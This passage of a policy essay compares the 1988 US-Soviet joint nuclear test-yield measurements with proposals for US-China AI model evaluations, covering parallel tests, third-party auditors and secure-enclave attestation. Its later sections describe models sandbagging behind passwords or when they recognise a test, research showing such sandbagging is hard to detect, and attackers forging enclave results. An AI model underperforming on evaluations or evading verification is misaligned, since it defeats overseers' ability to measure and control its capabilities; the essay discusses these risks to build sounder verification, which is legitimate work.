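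In 1976, the Air Force centre began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claim. The Reagan administration made the charge public, repeatedly telling Congress that Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

Officials also had to allow for random error, which makes some estimates too high and others too low. They described the American method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below.

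A country that cheated repeatedly would have been even more likely to be caught. With this amount of random error and the right correction for the rock, a 200-kiloton test has about a 20% chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less. If the errors are independent, the chance of five such tests all measuring that low is about one in 3,000.

A few readings above the 150-kiloton limit do not prove a violation. If a country tests at exactly the limit, about half its tests will measure above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and that about as many American tests did when analysts used the same method. It concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

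The American suspicion had some basis. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk became markedly bigger about two years after the limit took effect, possibly because Soviet officials had decided they could get away with larger tests. But the Soviet Union may also have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. Tests at Semipalatinsk had followed a similar pattern before the treaty.

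The seismologist Lynn Sykes later recalculated the yields using two kinds of seismic wave. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) put five Soviet tests slightly above the 150-kiloton limit, at 157 to 170 kilotons. All five were close enough to the limit to be consistent with compliance, but Sykes could not rule out violations of 10% or less. This was strong evidence against the large violations that American officials had warned of. The treaty's accompanying documents also allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

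Many of the people who defended the Soviet record were connected to one another. Gregory van der Vink directed the congressional study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that favoured a test ban. A sceptic could reasonably count them as fewer than three independent sources.

In February 1987, an official from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the Senate that the Soviet Union appeared to be observing the limit. This testimony was harder to dismiss because the laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and so had an interest in continued testing, yet the testimony weakened a main argument for delaying further restrictions.

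### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Private scientists got access to the area around the Soviet test site before the US government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, and they then set up three temporary ones. The Soviet Union suspended its nuclear tests from August 1985 until February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record.

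The scientists could still study the rock. Under the agreement, the Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size near the test site, and the stations recorded the waves. One explosion of about 10 tons (0.01 kilotons) gave a clear signal 255 kilometres away. Khalturin and colleagues list three such joint experiments in September 1987, using 9, 20 and 9 tons of explosive. The explosions could help show how the rock carried waves, but they were thousands of times smaller than a 150-kiloton bomb and so could not settle the yields of the largest weapons tests.

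Soviet scientists also took measurements in the United States. In April 1988, they recorded a conventional explosion in Nevada from Deep Springs, California, 130 miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*.

The White House did not welcome the private project. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing. The administration rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory. In June 1988 it told a House committee that comparing data from such stations with its preferred method "would serve no practical purpose".

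### Two explosions in 1988

The administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that measures an explosion from close by. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. Scientists calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the surrounding rock.

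American officials called this a direct measurement, but it has errors of its own. For a bomb of about 150 kilotons, a mistake of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismic methods could do as well once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site by using explosions of known yield to find the site's own formula.

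In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site and let the other measure the explosion there. They had agreed that both yields would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. Each side could use both seismic instruments and hydrodynamic methods such as CORRTEX.

| Explosion | Measurement | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, August | American, on site (CORRTEX, two cables) | 155 and 163 |
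| Nevada, August | Soviet, from distant seismic stations | 140 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | American, on site (hydrodynamic) | 115 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Soviet, on site (hydrodynamic) | 122 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Sykes and Göran Ekström, from seismic records | 113 |

The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans, because the method they trusted most put their own test above the limit. An American negotiator insisted that the true yield was clearly below it. He was probably right, since both CORRTEX readings were within the method's stated error, but Soviet officials had given the same kind of explanation for years. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out the irony and reported that Soviet seismic measurements showed the test was within the limit. TASS had a motive to report this, because that finding also supported the method Washington had dismissed.

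The two on-site estimates of the Soviet explosion's yield differed by about 6%. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two kinds of seismic wave and got almost the same yield. They used formulas worked out beforehand, so they had little room to adjust the result after newspapers reported the on-site figures. Their method could not guarantee such close agreement. Its 95% uncertainty was a factor of 1.62, so a true yield anywhere from about 70 to 183 kilotons would have been consistent with their data.

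Combining methods reduces random error. If each of *n* independent methods is accurate to within a factor *K*, their average is accurate to within a factor of

K^(1/√n)

Averaging three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the methods share, such as a wrong assumption about the rock. Scientists needed an explosion of known size to correct such an error, and the September test came close to providing one.

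The public saw little of this evidence. Three years later both governments still kept the official yields secret, and the on-site figures in the table come from newspaper reports. Van der Vink and Paine write that Moscow was willing to release the Soviet data but that Washington refused. A former American negotiator said that the two sides had never agreed on a release.

Other evidence was easier for outsiders to check. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier explosions. Recordings from Norway were available for four of the larger ones, and the strength of the recorded signals matched the published yields to within 30%. Norway was an American ally, so it was unlikely to have skewed the recordings to help Moscow. Sykes also derived a formula for yield without the Soviet figures and found that adding them barely changed it. His estimates for two 1972 tests were 154 and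 138 kilotons, and the Soviet figures were 165 and 140.

### How far politics decided the matter

The Bush administration's February 1990 report to Congress said that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, and no longer called violations "likely". By then negotiators had worked out detailed new verification protocols that provided for on-site measurement, and the Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990.

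The joint experiment may have helped, because it showed that the on-site method worked in both countries and that foreign scientists could use it at a secret weapons site. But scientists had mostly answered the question of Soviet compliance before the experiment. Livermore had testified 18 months earlier, and the congressional study had come out in May 1988. The head of the US arms control agency still repeated the charge of Soviet noncompliance that June. Administration witnesses called the study "flawed" but did not supply technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

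Van der Vink and Paine argue that the real dispute was over whether to stop nuclear testing altogether. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a complete ban, and arguing about accuracy at 150 kilotons delayed any discussion of one. CORRTEX suited opponents of a ban because it needs a hole drilled in advance beside an announced test, so it cannot detect a secret one. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who also opposed a ban, wrote in 1988 that some in government regarded the method's "inherent limitations" as "virtues".

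Van der Vink and Paine were advocates, and some officials must have sincerely believed that Moscow was cheating. Gaffney's account is stronger evidence because he was on the other side of the argument. Carter's decisions also fit the political explanation. He wanted a complete ban, so he withdrew the 1974 treaty from the Senate to avoid spending effort on a lesser one. So two presidents with opposite aims left the treaty unratified, neither mainly because of seismology.

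Soviet leaders had political reasons to cooperate too. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Moscow had gone along with the American approach so as "not to offend" Washington while it sought cuts in strategic nuclear weapons and in conventional forces in Europe.

On this evidence, the dispute ended when it did for political reasons, but the joint experiment affected how it could end. Without it, a president who wanted to drop the accusation would have had to rely on a method that his own officials had called inadequate. The new arrangements had little practical use on the Soviet side, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, a month after the Senate vote.

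### Applying the precedent to AI

Several features of the 1988 experiment, including reciprocal access, could work for AI, and some current proposals for shared tests resemble it. Each government let the other's scientists into its test site in return for the same access, so neither had to admit that it was the suspect. American and Chinese testers could watch each other test a model from each country on the same terms.

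CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could also calibrate their evaluations by both testing an older open-weight model whose abilities are well known. If one of them consistently scored it five points lower, both would know about the difference before they argued over a newer model. The American and Singaporean institutes traced a gap between their mathematics scores in a similar way in 2024.

A correction found in this way would apply only to similar tests. Sykes had to divide one testing area at Semipalatinsk into three parts, because an explosion of the same size looked about 50% larger at one end than at the other. A correction from a mathematics test would probably be useless for a hacking test, and one from an old model might not fit a new model.

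Testers could also use two methods on one model, such as a set of short hacking challenges and a long attack on a simulated network. If both indicated the same level of danger, a rival would find it harder to dismiss the result as a quirk of one test. As with the seismic methods, this helps only if the two tests do not share a fault.

The comparison is weaker in another respect. A nuclear explosion has one true yield, and every instrument in 1988 was estimating it. A model's measured ability depends on how testers elicit it, so two laboratories can report different scores and both be right.

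Deception is also easier with AI, because a developer could train a model to underperform whenever it recognises a test. The visiting scientists in 1988 mainly wanted to learn about the ground, so Moscow could not have misled them by exploding an unusually small bomb as long as they measured its yield correctly.

Models also change after testing. A developer can update one overnight, and anyone with an open model's weights can copy it and remove its safeguards, so a result describes a particular version in a particular set-up. Outsiders also cannot detect AI tests from a distance, as they can nuclear tests. *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site* describes how a Soviet station at Borovoye recorded American explosions from 10,000 kilometres away, but nobody in Beijing can detect the NSA testing a model in Maryland.

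Giving the other side access could also reveal more in AI testing than it did in nuclear testing. Visitors could measure a bomb's shock wave without seeing its design, but thorough testing of a closed model carries the risk of distillation, in which testers use the model's outputs to train another model. Open-weight models avoid this problem, and both sides can repeat a test on identical copies as often as they like, which they could not do with bombs.

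The American and Soviet governments had also agreed on a limit 14 years before they measured nuclear tests together. They therefore agreed on what a reading of 140 kilotons meant, even though officials had set the limit by bargaining. The United States and China have no such limit for AI, so they could agree on a score and still disagree about whether it shows danger.

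## Designs for a test that both sides could accept

Most current proposals for AI require less access than the 1988 nuclear experiment did. The least demanding would have American and Chinese experts only describe how they test models. The most demanding would use a sealed computer to run one side's secret test on the other side's secret model. Other proposals fall in between, with tests that both countries could run on models anyone can download. These tests require little access and still let each side check the other's work.

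### Exchanging methods and vocabulary

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, calls for technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share testing protocols, red-teaming techniques and ways of making models safer. They would start with cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. The proposal rules out bargaining, so neither side would adopt a test only because the other had. Chip exports, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to give up open models would stay off the agenda.

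Some of the analysts MacCarthy and Schonander cite are more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American models. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the governments could define red lines for dangers such as AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments will first have to restore a minimum of trust through regular contact.

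One of two similar proposals from the Carnegie Endowment, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), would start with how to test models for extreme risks, such as how to organise a red team. Under this proposal, neither side would explain how it prompts models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge that it feeds into models in fields such as biology.

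In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would make its own models safer for its own reasons and tell the other how it tests them. Sheehan would want even adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". Nobody can measure safety that precisely in advance, so officials would probably argue over each technique.

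Both Singer and the Brookings proposal partly blame the choice of delegates for the disappointing Geneva talks of 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent foreign policy officials who, according to Singer, wanted export controls lifted.

This kind of exchange has some Chinese support. A scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic but favours technical exchanges on evaluation, shared terminology, and joint or parallel exercises. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) says its unofficial dialogue with American researchers has produced three reports on AI terms. In Washington, the Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat", a phrase Chinese state media had also used, and to set up a working group on how each side uses testing.

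In an exchange of this kind, each side would reveal its general methods but no models, test questions or results. Shared methods would make later measurements easier to compare, and shared definitions would help the two sides agree on what counts as dangerous. But the exchange would produce no results for either side to accept, and it would do little to show that a proposed remedy is not a ploy.

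Sheehan argues that such talks can still inform each side about the other. American officials could not take China's word that it was testing for a danger, but a long technical conversation would show them whether their Chinese counterparts had thought hard about it. That is plausible, since detailed understanding is harder to fake than a promise, but a government can understand a danger well and still decide to run the risk.

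Bucknall and colleagues rated verification research and shared protocols as easier areas for rivals to cooperate in than infrastructure and evaluations. For each area, they asked whether the work would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

The researchers found that the risk of cooperating on evaluations depends heavily on the form of cooperation. Writing a benchmark together poses little risk, and so does testing for false or biased content, which requires no military secrets. A joint exercise is riskier if it gives foreign colleagues privileged access to the testing systems or the models, which they could then compromise. A rival that helped write verification software could also hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the software in the open and paying people to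 find flaws in it.

### Parallel tests of open-weight models

In parallel testing, each side runs an agreed test on its own computers and the two then compare results. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue for starting with open-weight models, which they say neither country would need blind trust or special infrastructure to check. Both governments also want open models to thrive, and a serious accident with one could turn the public in both countries against open models. Loke and Casper propose a technical working group that could later develop shared standards for high-risk open models.

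Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks as similar to his own company's. This is a loose precedent for a test both sides could accept and a rare case of an American developer endorsing a Chinese measurement, though "similar" could cover large differences in the scores.

The models are already public, so a parallel test would mainly show how well each laboratory can draw out a model's abilities. It would greatly strengthen the claim that the measurement is right. It would also help show that both countries share the danger, because criminals in either one can download the same files.

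The two sides would still disagree about the remedy. A programme limited to open models would leave out the strongest American models and mostly find faults in Chinese products. Including American open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would reduce this imbalance but not remove it. Loke and Casper warn that each side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

### A worked example

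Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted to measure the hacking ability of a new Chinese open-weight model. The arrangement and all the scores here are invented. Before the test, they could agree on these terms:

- Each laboratory writes 100 tasks, using only software flaws that manufacturers have already fixed.
- They exchange the tasks after the developer has published the model, so the developer cannot have trained it on them.
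- Both laboratories run every task ten times, with the same tools and instructions and a limit of two million tokens per attempt.
- Both also run the tasks on a reference model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which each has tested before.
- Both keep full transcripts and exchange them if the results disagree.

The laboratories subtract the gap on the reference model, which comes from their set-ups and not from the new model:

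adjusted gap = (gap on the new model) − (gap on the reference model)

They also need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the adjusted gap, which is its typical random variation, is at most

1 / √(tasks × attempts per task)

With 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, the standard error of the adjusted gap can be as high as 1/√2000, or about 2.2 percentage points. A gap of more than 6 points would arise by chance in fewer than one test in a hundred, so the laboratories agree beforehand to count any larger gap as a disagreement. With only one attempt per task, the standard error could reach 7 points, and the same rule could give a false alarm in about 40% of honest comparisons.

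| Model | American score | Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 31% | 27% | 4 points |
| New model | 58% | 49% | 9 points |
| Adjusted gap | | | 5 points |

The laboratories' scores differ by 9 points on the new model and by 4 points on the reference model. The adjusted gap is therefore 5 points, which counts as agreement under the rule. If the Chinese laboratory had scored the new model at 44%, the adjusted gap would have been 10 points. The laboratories would then have exchanged transcripts and looked for a cause, as the American and Singaporean institutes did in 2024. They would have had reason to suspect cheating only if nobody could explain the gap.

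The laboratories need a separate rule for deciding when a score indicates danger. If they had agreed to require stronger safeguards at a score of 50%, the American result would be above that threshold and the Chinese one just below it, even though the two results count as agreeing. They could agree in advance to use the average, which here is 53.5%.

With these numbers, a laboratory that lowered the new model's score by 10 points would exceed the limit about 96% of the time. One that lowered it by 3 points would do so only about 9% of the time, so the test reliably detects only large distortions. A dishonest laboratory could also lower both models' scores equally, and the correction would hide the fraud. A third laboratory could guard against this by running the reference model too.

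The test would also take a lot of computing power, especially for a Chinese institute with few advanced chips. The two models would make 4,000 attempts in each laboratory and could use up to eight billion tokens.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could spoil this test even if both laboratories were honest, because they would report the same low score and wrongly take their agreement as reassurance.

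*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, examines how well testers can detect models made to underperform. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two.

After up to 160 hours of work, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three honest ones to be sandbagging. The first team had given the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. When the second team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

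Testers were much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. When they briefly trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, its full performance returned. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. This is a smaller problem for judging risk, because testers mainly need to know what the model can do. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could add a short round of this training to their protocol and count the higher of the scores before and after it.

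This might not work on every model. Taylor and colleagues used versions of one Llama model and questions with clear right answers. They caution that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore than one that deliberately underperforms without being trained to. In their survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024, posted online in 2025), Scher and Thiergart write that it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out a sufficiently advanced system's full ability. Training also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers rarely get for closed models.

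### Testers from a third country

A third country might be able to test a closed model that a rival cannot download, as Britain did with Claude Mythos. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, UK AISI was the only tester outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, and it published its evaluation within a week.

However, the arrangement depends on the developer's consent. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Beijing could not rely on a check that an American company can refuse. An agreement would have to commit developers in advance to allowing the tests, and would preferably cover one closed model from each country.

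The developer would reveal its model to a third country, which would test it, and neither rival would see the other's models or test questions. This would mainly strengthen the claim that the measurement is right, to the extent that both sides trust the tester. Beijing would probably accept Singapore more easily than Britain. The tester's report would not settle what counts as dangerous, and the rival would still have to judge whether the danger applied to it.

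Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes a neutral technical body that would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would then test every model, including Chinese open ones, against those standards. The proposal's weakness is enforcement. It suggests that the United States could bar platforms such as Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that haven't passed American safety certification. Beijing would probably see this as a trade barrier, even if it accepted every test result.

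Private auditors could also do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which comes from AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes four levels of assurance about a company's safety claims:

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
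| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Compromised hardware or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

According to AVERI's proposal, a very sceptical reader would not rely on level 3 when the stakes were very high. A rival government is likely to be such a reader. Level 4 is meant to be "treaty-grade", and AVERI suggests that checking US-China cooperation on safety standards may require it. Auditors would make unannounced inspections and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. AVERI said in January 2026 that level 4 was not yet feasible but could be by late 2027 with heavy investment.

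These levels apply to whole companies. A government that only wants to know whether one open-weight model can write attack code needs much less, because it can repeat the test itself.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Protected testing is meant for cases where the developer will not share the model and the tester will not share the questions. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. It also uses a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single number in the file changes the code, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same code.

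An attested evaluation could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its model. This commits it to that version without revealing the model.
2. The tester publishes the fingerprint of its hidden tasks and scoring program, so it cannot change them later.
3. The enclave starts up and sends both sides a signed list of the software it has loaded. Each side checks that the chip's signature is genuine and that the software is what they agreed on.
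4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the tester sends the encrypted tasks. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave checks both against the published fingerprints, runs the model on the tasks and calculates the score.
6. The enclave signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the score, sends it to both sides and erases everything else.

The signed statement proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of tasks, if the hardware and the agreed software worked properly. The tester could not have replaced the tasks after seeing a disappointing result, and the developer could not have trained on them. Other governments can check the signature without seeing the model or the tasks. If the tester later retires and publishes the tasks, anyone can confirm that they match the fingerprint and judge whether they were fair.

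Fingerprints are also useful without special hardware. Before its next test, CAISI could publish a fingerprint of its full test plan, then reveal the plan afterwards. With almost no extra work, this would prove that CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, which DeepSeek had to take on trust for V4.

Trials have progressed quickly. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small 2024 pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic that used an openly available model in place of Anthropic's own. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Cambridge that linked the fingerprints of a small Llama model, the test program and the data to a signed result. Running the system cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running the model on an ordinary graphics chip, mostly because the enclave could use only general-purpose processors.

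*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test that Google announced in August 2026. The test used real secrets on both sides, so Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

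*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method adds less than 5% to the computing required, and that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles. The paper explains the method without giving scores for Gemini, so it shows that such a test is possible but not that the model is safe. The test ran on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many.

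### What a signed result leaves open

A signed result does not show that the public is using the model the enclave tested. The developer could submit a careful model for testing and release a different one. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave too, so that each answer comes with proof of which model produced it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that testers could instead repeat some questions through the public service and see whether the model behaves the same way. This check is weaker, and it reveals the questions to the developer.

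The signature also does not show that the tester brought out the model's full ability. An enclave will sign a low score even if the instructions were poor, the model had too few attempts, or it deliberately underperformed. The two sides could approve a program that briefly trains the model inside the enclave to bring out more of its ability, but every added operation would give both sides more code to inspect.

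The hardest problem for rivals is trusting the hardware. An enclave protects its users as long as the chipmaker and the company running the computer do not collude against them. In the Gemini test, Google supplied the model, ran the data centre, and signed and verified the enclave's report. Google also kept some of its code secret, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but a Chinese official would be much less willing than AVERI to accept them.

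The chips in the Gemini test came from Intel and NVIDIA, American companies that Washington might be able to pressure. Researchers at Fudan University report that Chinese fears of tampering and back doors grew in January 2026, when a US rule required certain chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. American officials would have the same worry about an enclave on a Chinese chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can resist a well-resourced government. Security researchers have since tapped the memory connections of fully updated Intel machines and extracted the secret signing keys, which an attacker could use to forge a result.

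Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. If an American chip and a Chinese chip both signed the same score, each side could rely on the chip it trusted. But secrets could also leak from each additional machine, and an American company would be very unlikely to load its best model onto a Chinese chip.

Rivals may therefore find the method most useful for open-weight models, where only the tasks are secret. CAISI could run its private PortBench tasks on a DeepSeek model in an enclave and publish the signed score. DeepSeek would then have evidence that CAISI had tested the right model on tasks fixed in advance, but it would not know whether the tasks were fair until CAISI released them. The method also would not work for large open models until enclaves can span many chips.

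For closed models, Scher and Thiergart think greater access can partly make up for weak technology. Inspectors could watch the test in person, or both governments could use a data centre they trust not to leak. In either case, the developer and its government would have to accept much more intrusion than an enclave requires.

Even perfect hardware would show only that the score was measured correctly, not that it indicates danger or that the other country should act on it.

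### Objections to testing with a rival

Critics worry that a joint test would teach the rival how to build more capable models. This is a real risk for advanced elicitation techniques and for tasks that draw on secret knowledge. But the United States has shared safety techniques selectively with a rival before. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

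A parallel test could likewise use public prompting methods and software flaws that manufacturers have already fixed. A high score would still be good evidence of danger, but a low score would be weak reassurance because each side would have held back its best techniques.

Joint testing could also make a rival look more responsible than it is. A Chinese company might advertise that Americans had tested its model, or Beijing might present the exercise as approval of its political controls on AI. An American company could likewise advertise a Chinese laboratory's involvement. The laboratories could limit this by publishing scores without certifying the models, and by leaving political questions out of the test. Companies could still quote the results selectively, but publishing them in full would make this easier to expose.

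The objection about delay has the strongest historical support, because American officials spent years arguing about the accuracy of nuclear measurements while opposing a complete test ban. A government could use AI talks in the same way, by refusing to restrict its companies until every technical dispute was settled. The parallel approach reduces this danger, since neither country has to wait for the other before acting. A deadline for publishing results, even if the laboratories still disagreed, would reduce it further.

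Sheehan would walk away from talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety promises for chips, and also admits that safety in parallel may not be enough. If models become dangerous faster than the two governments can build confidence, the governments may need binding limits before they have tests that both trust.
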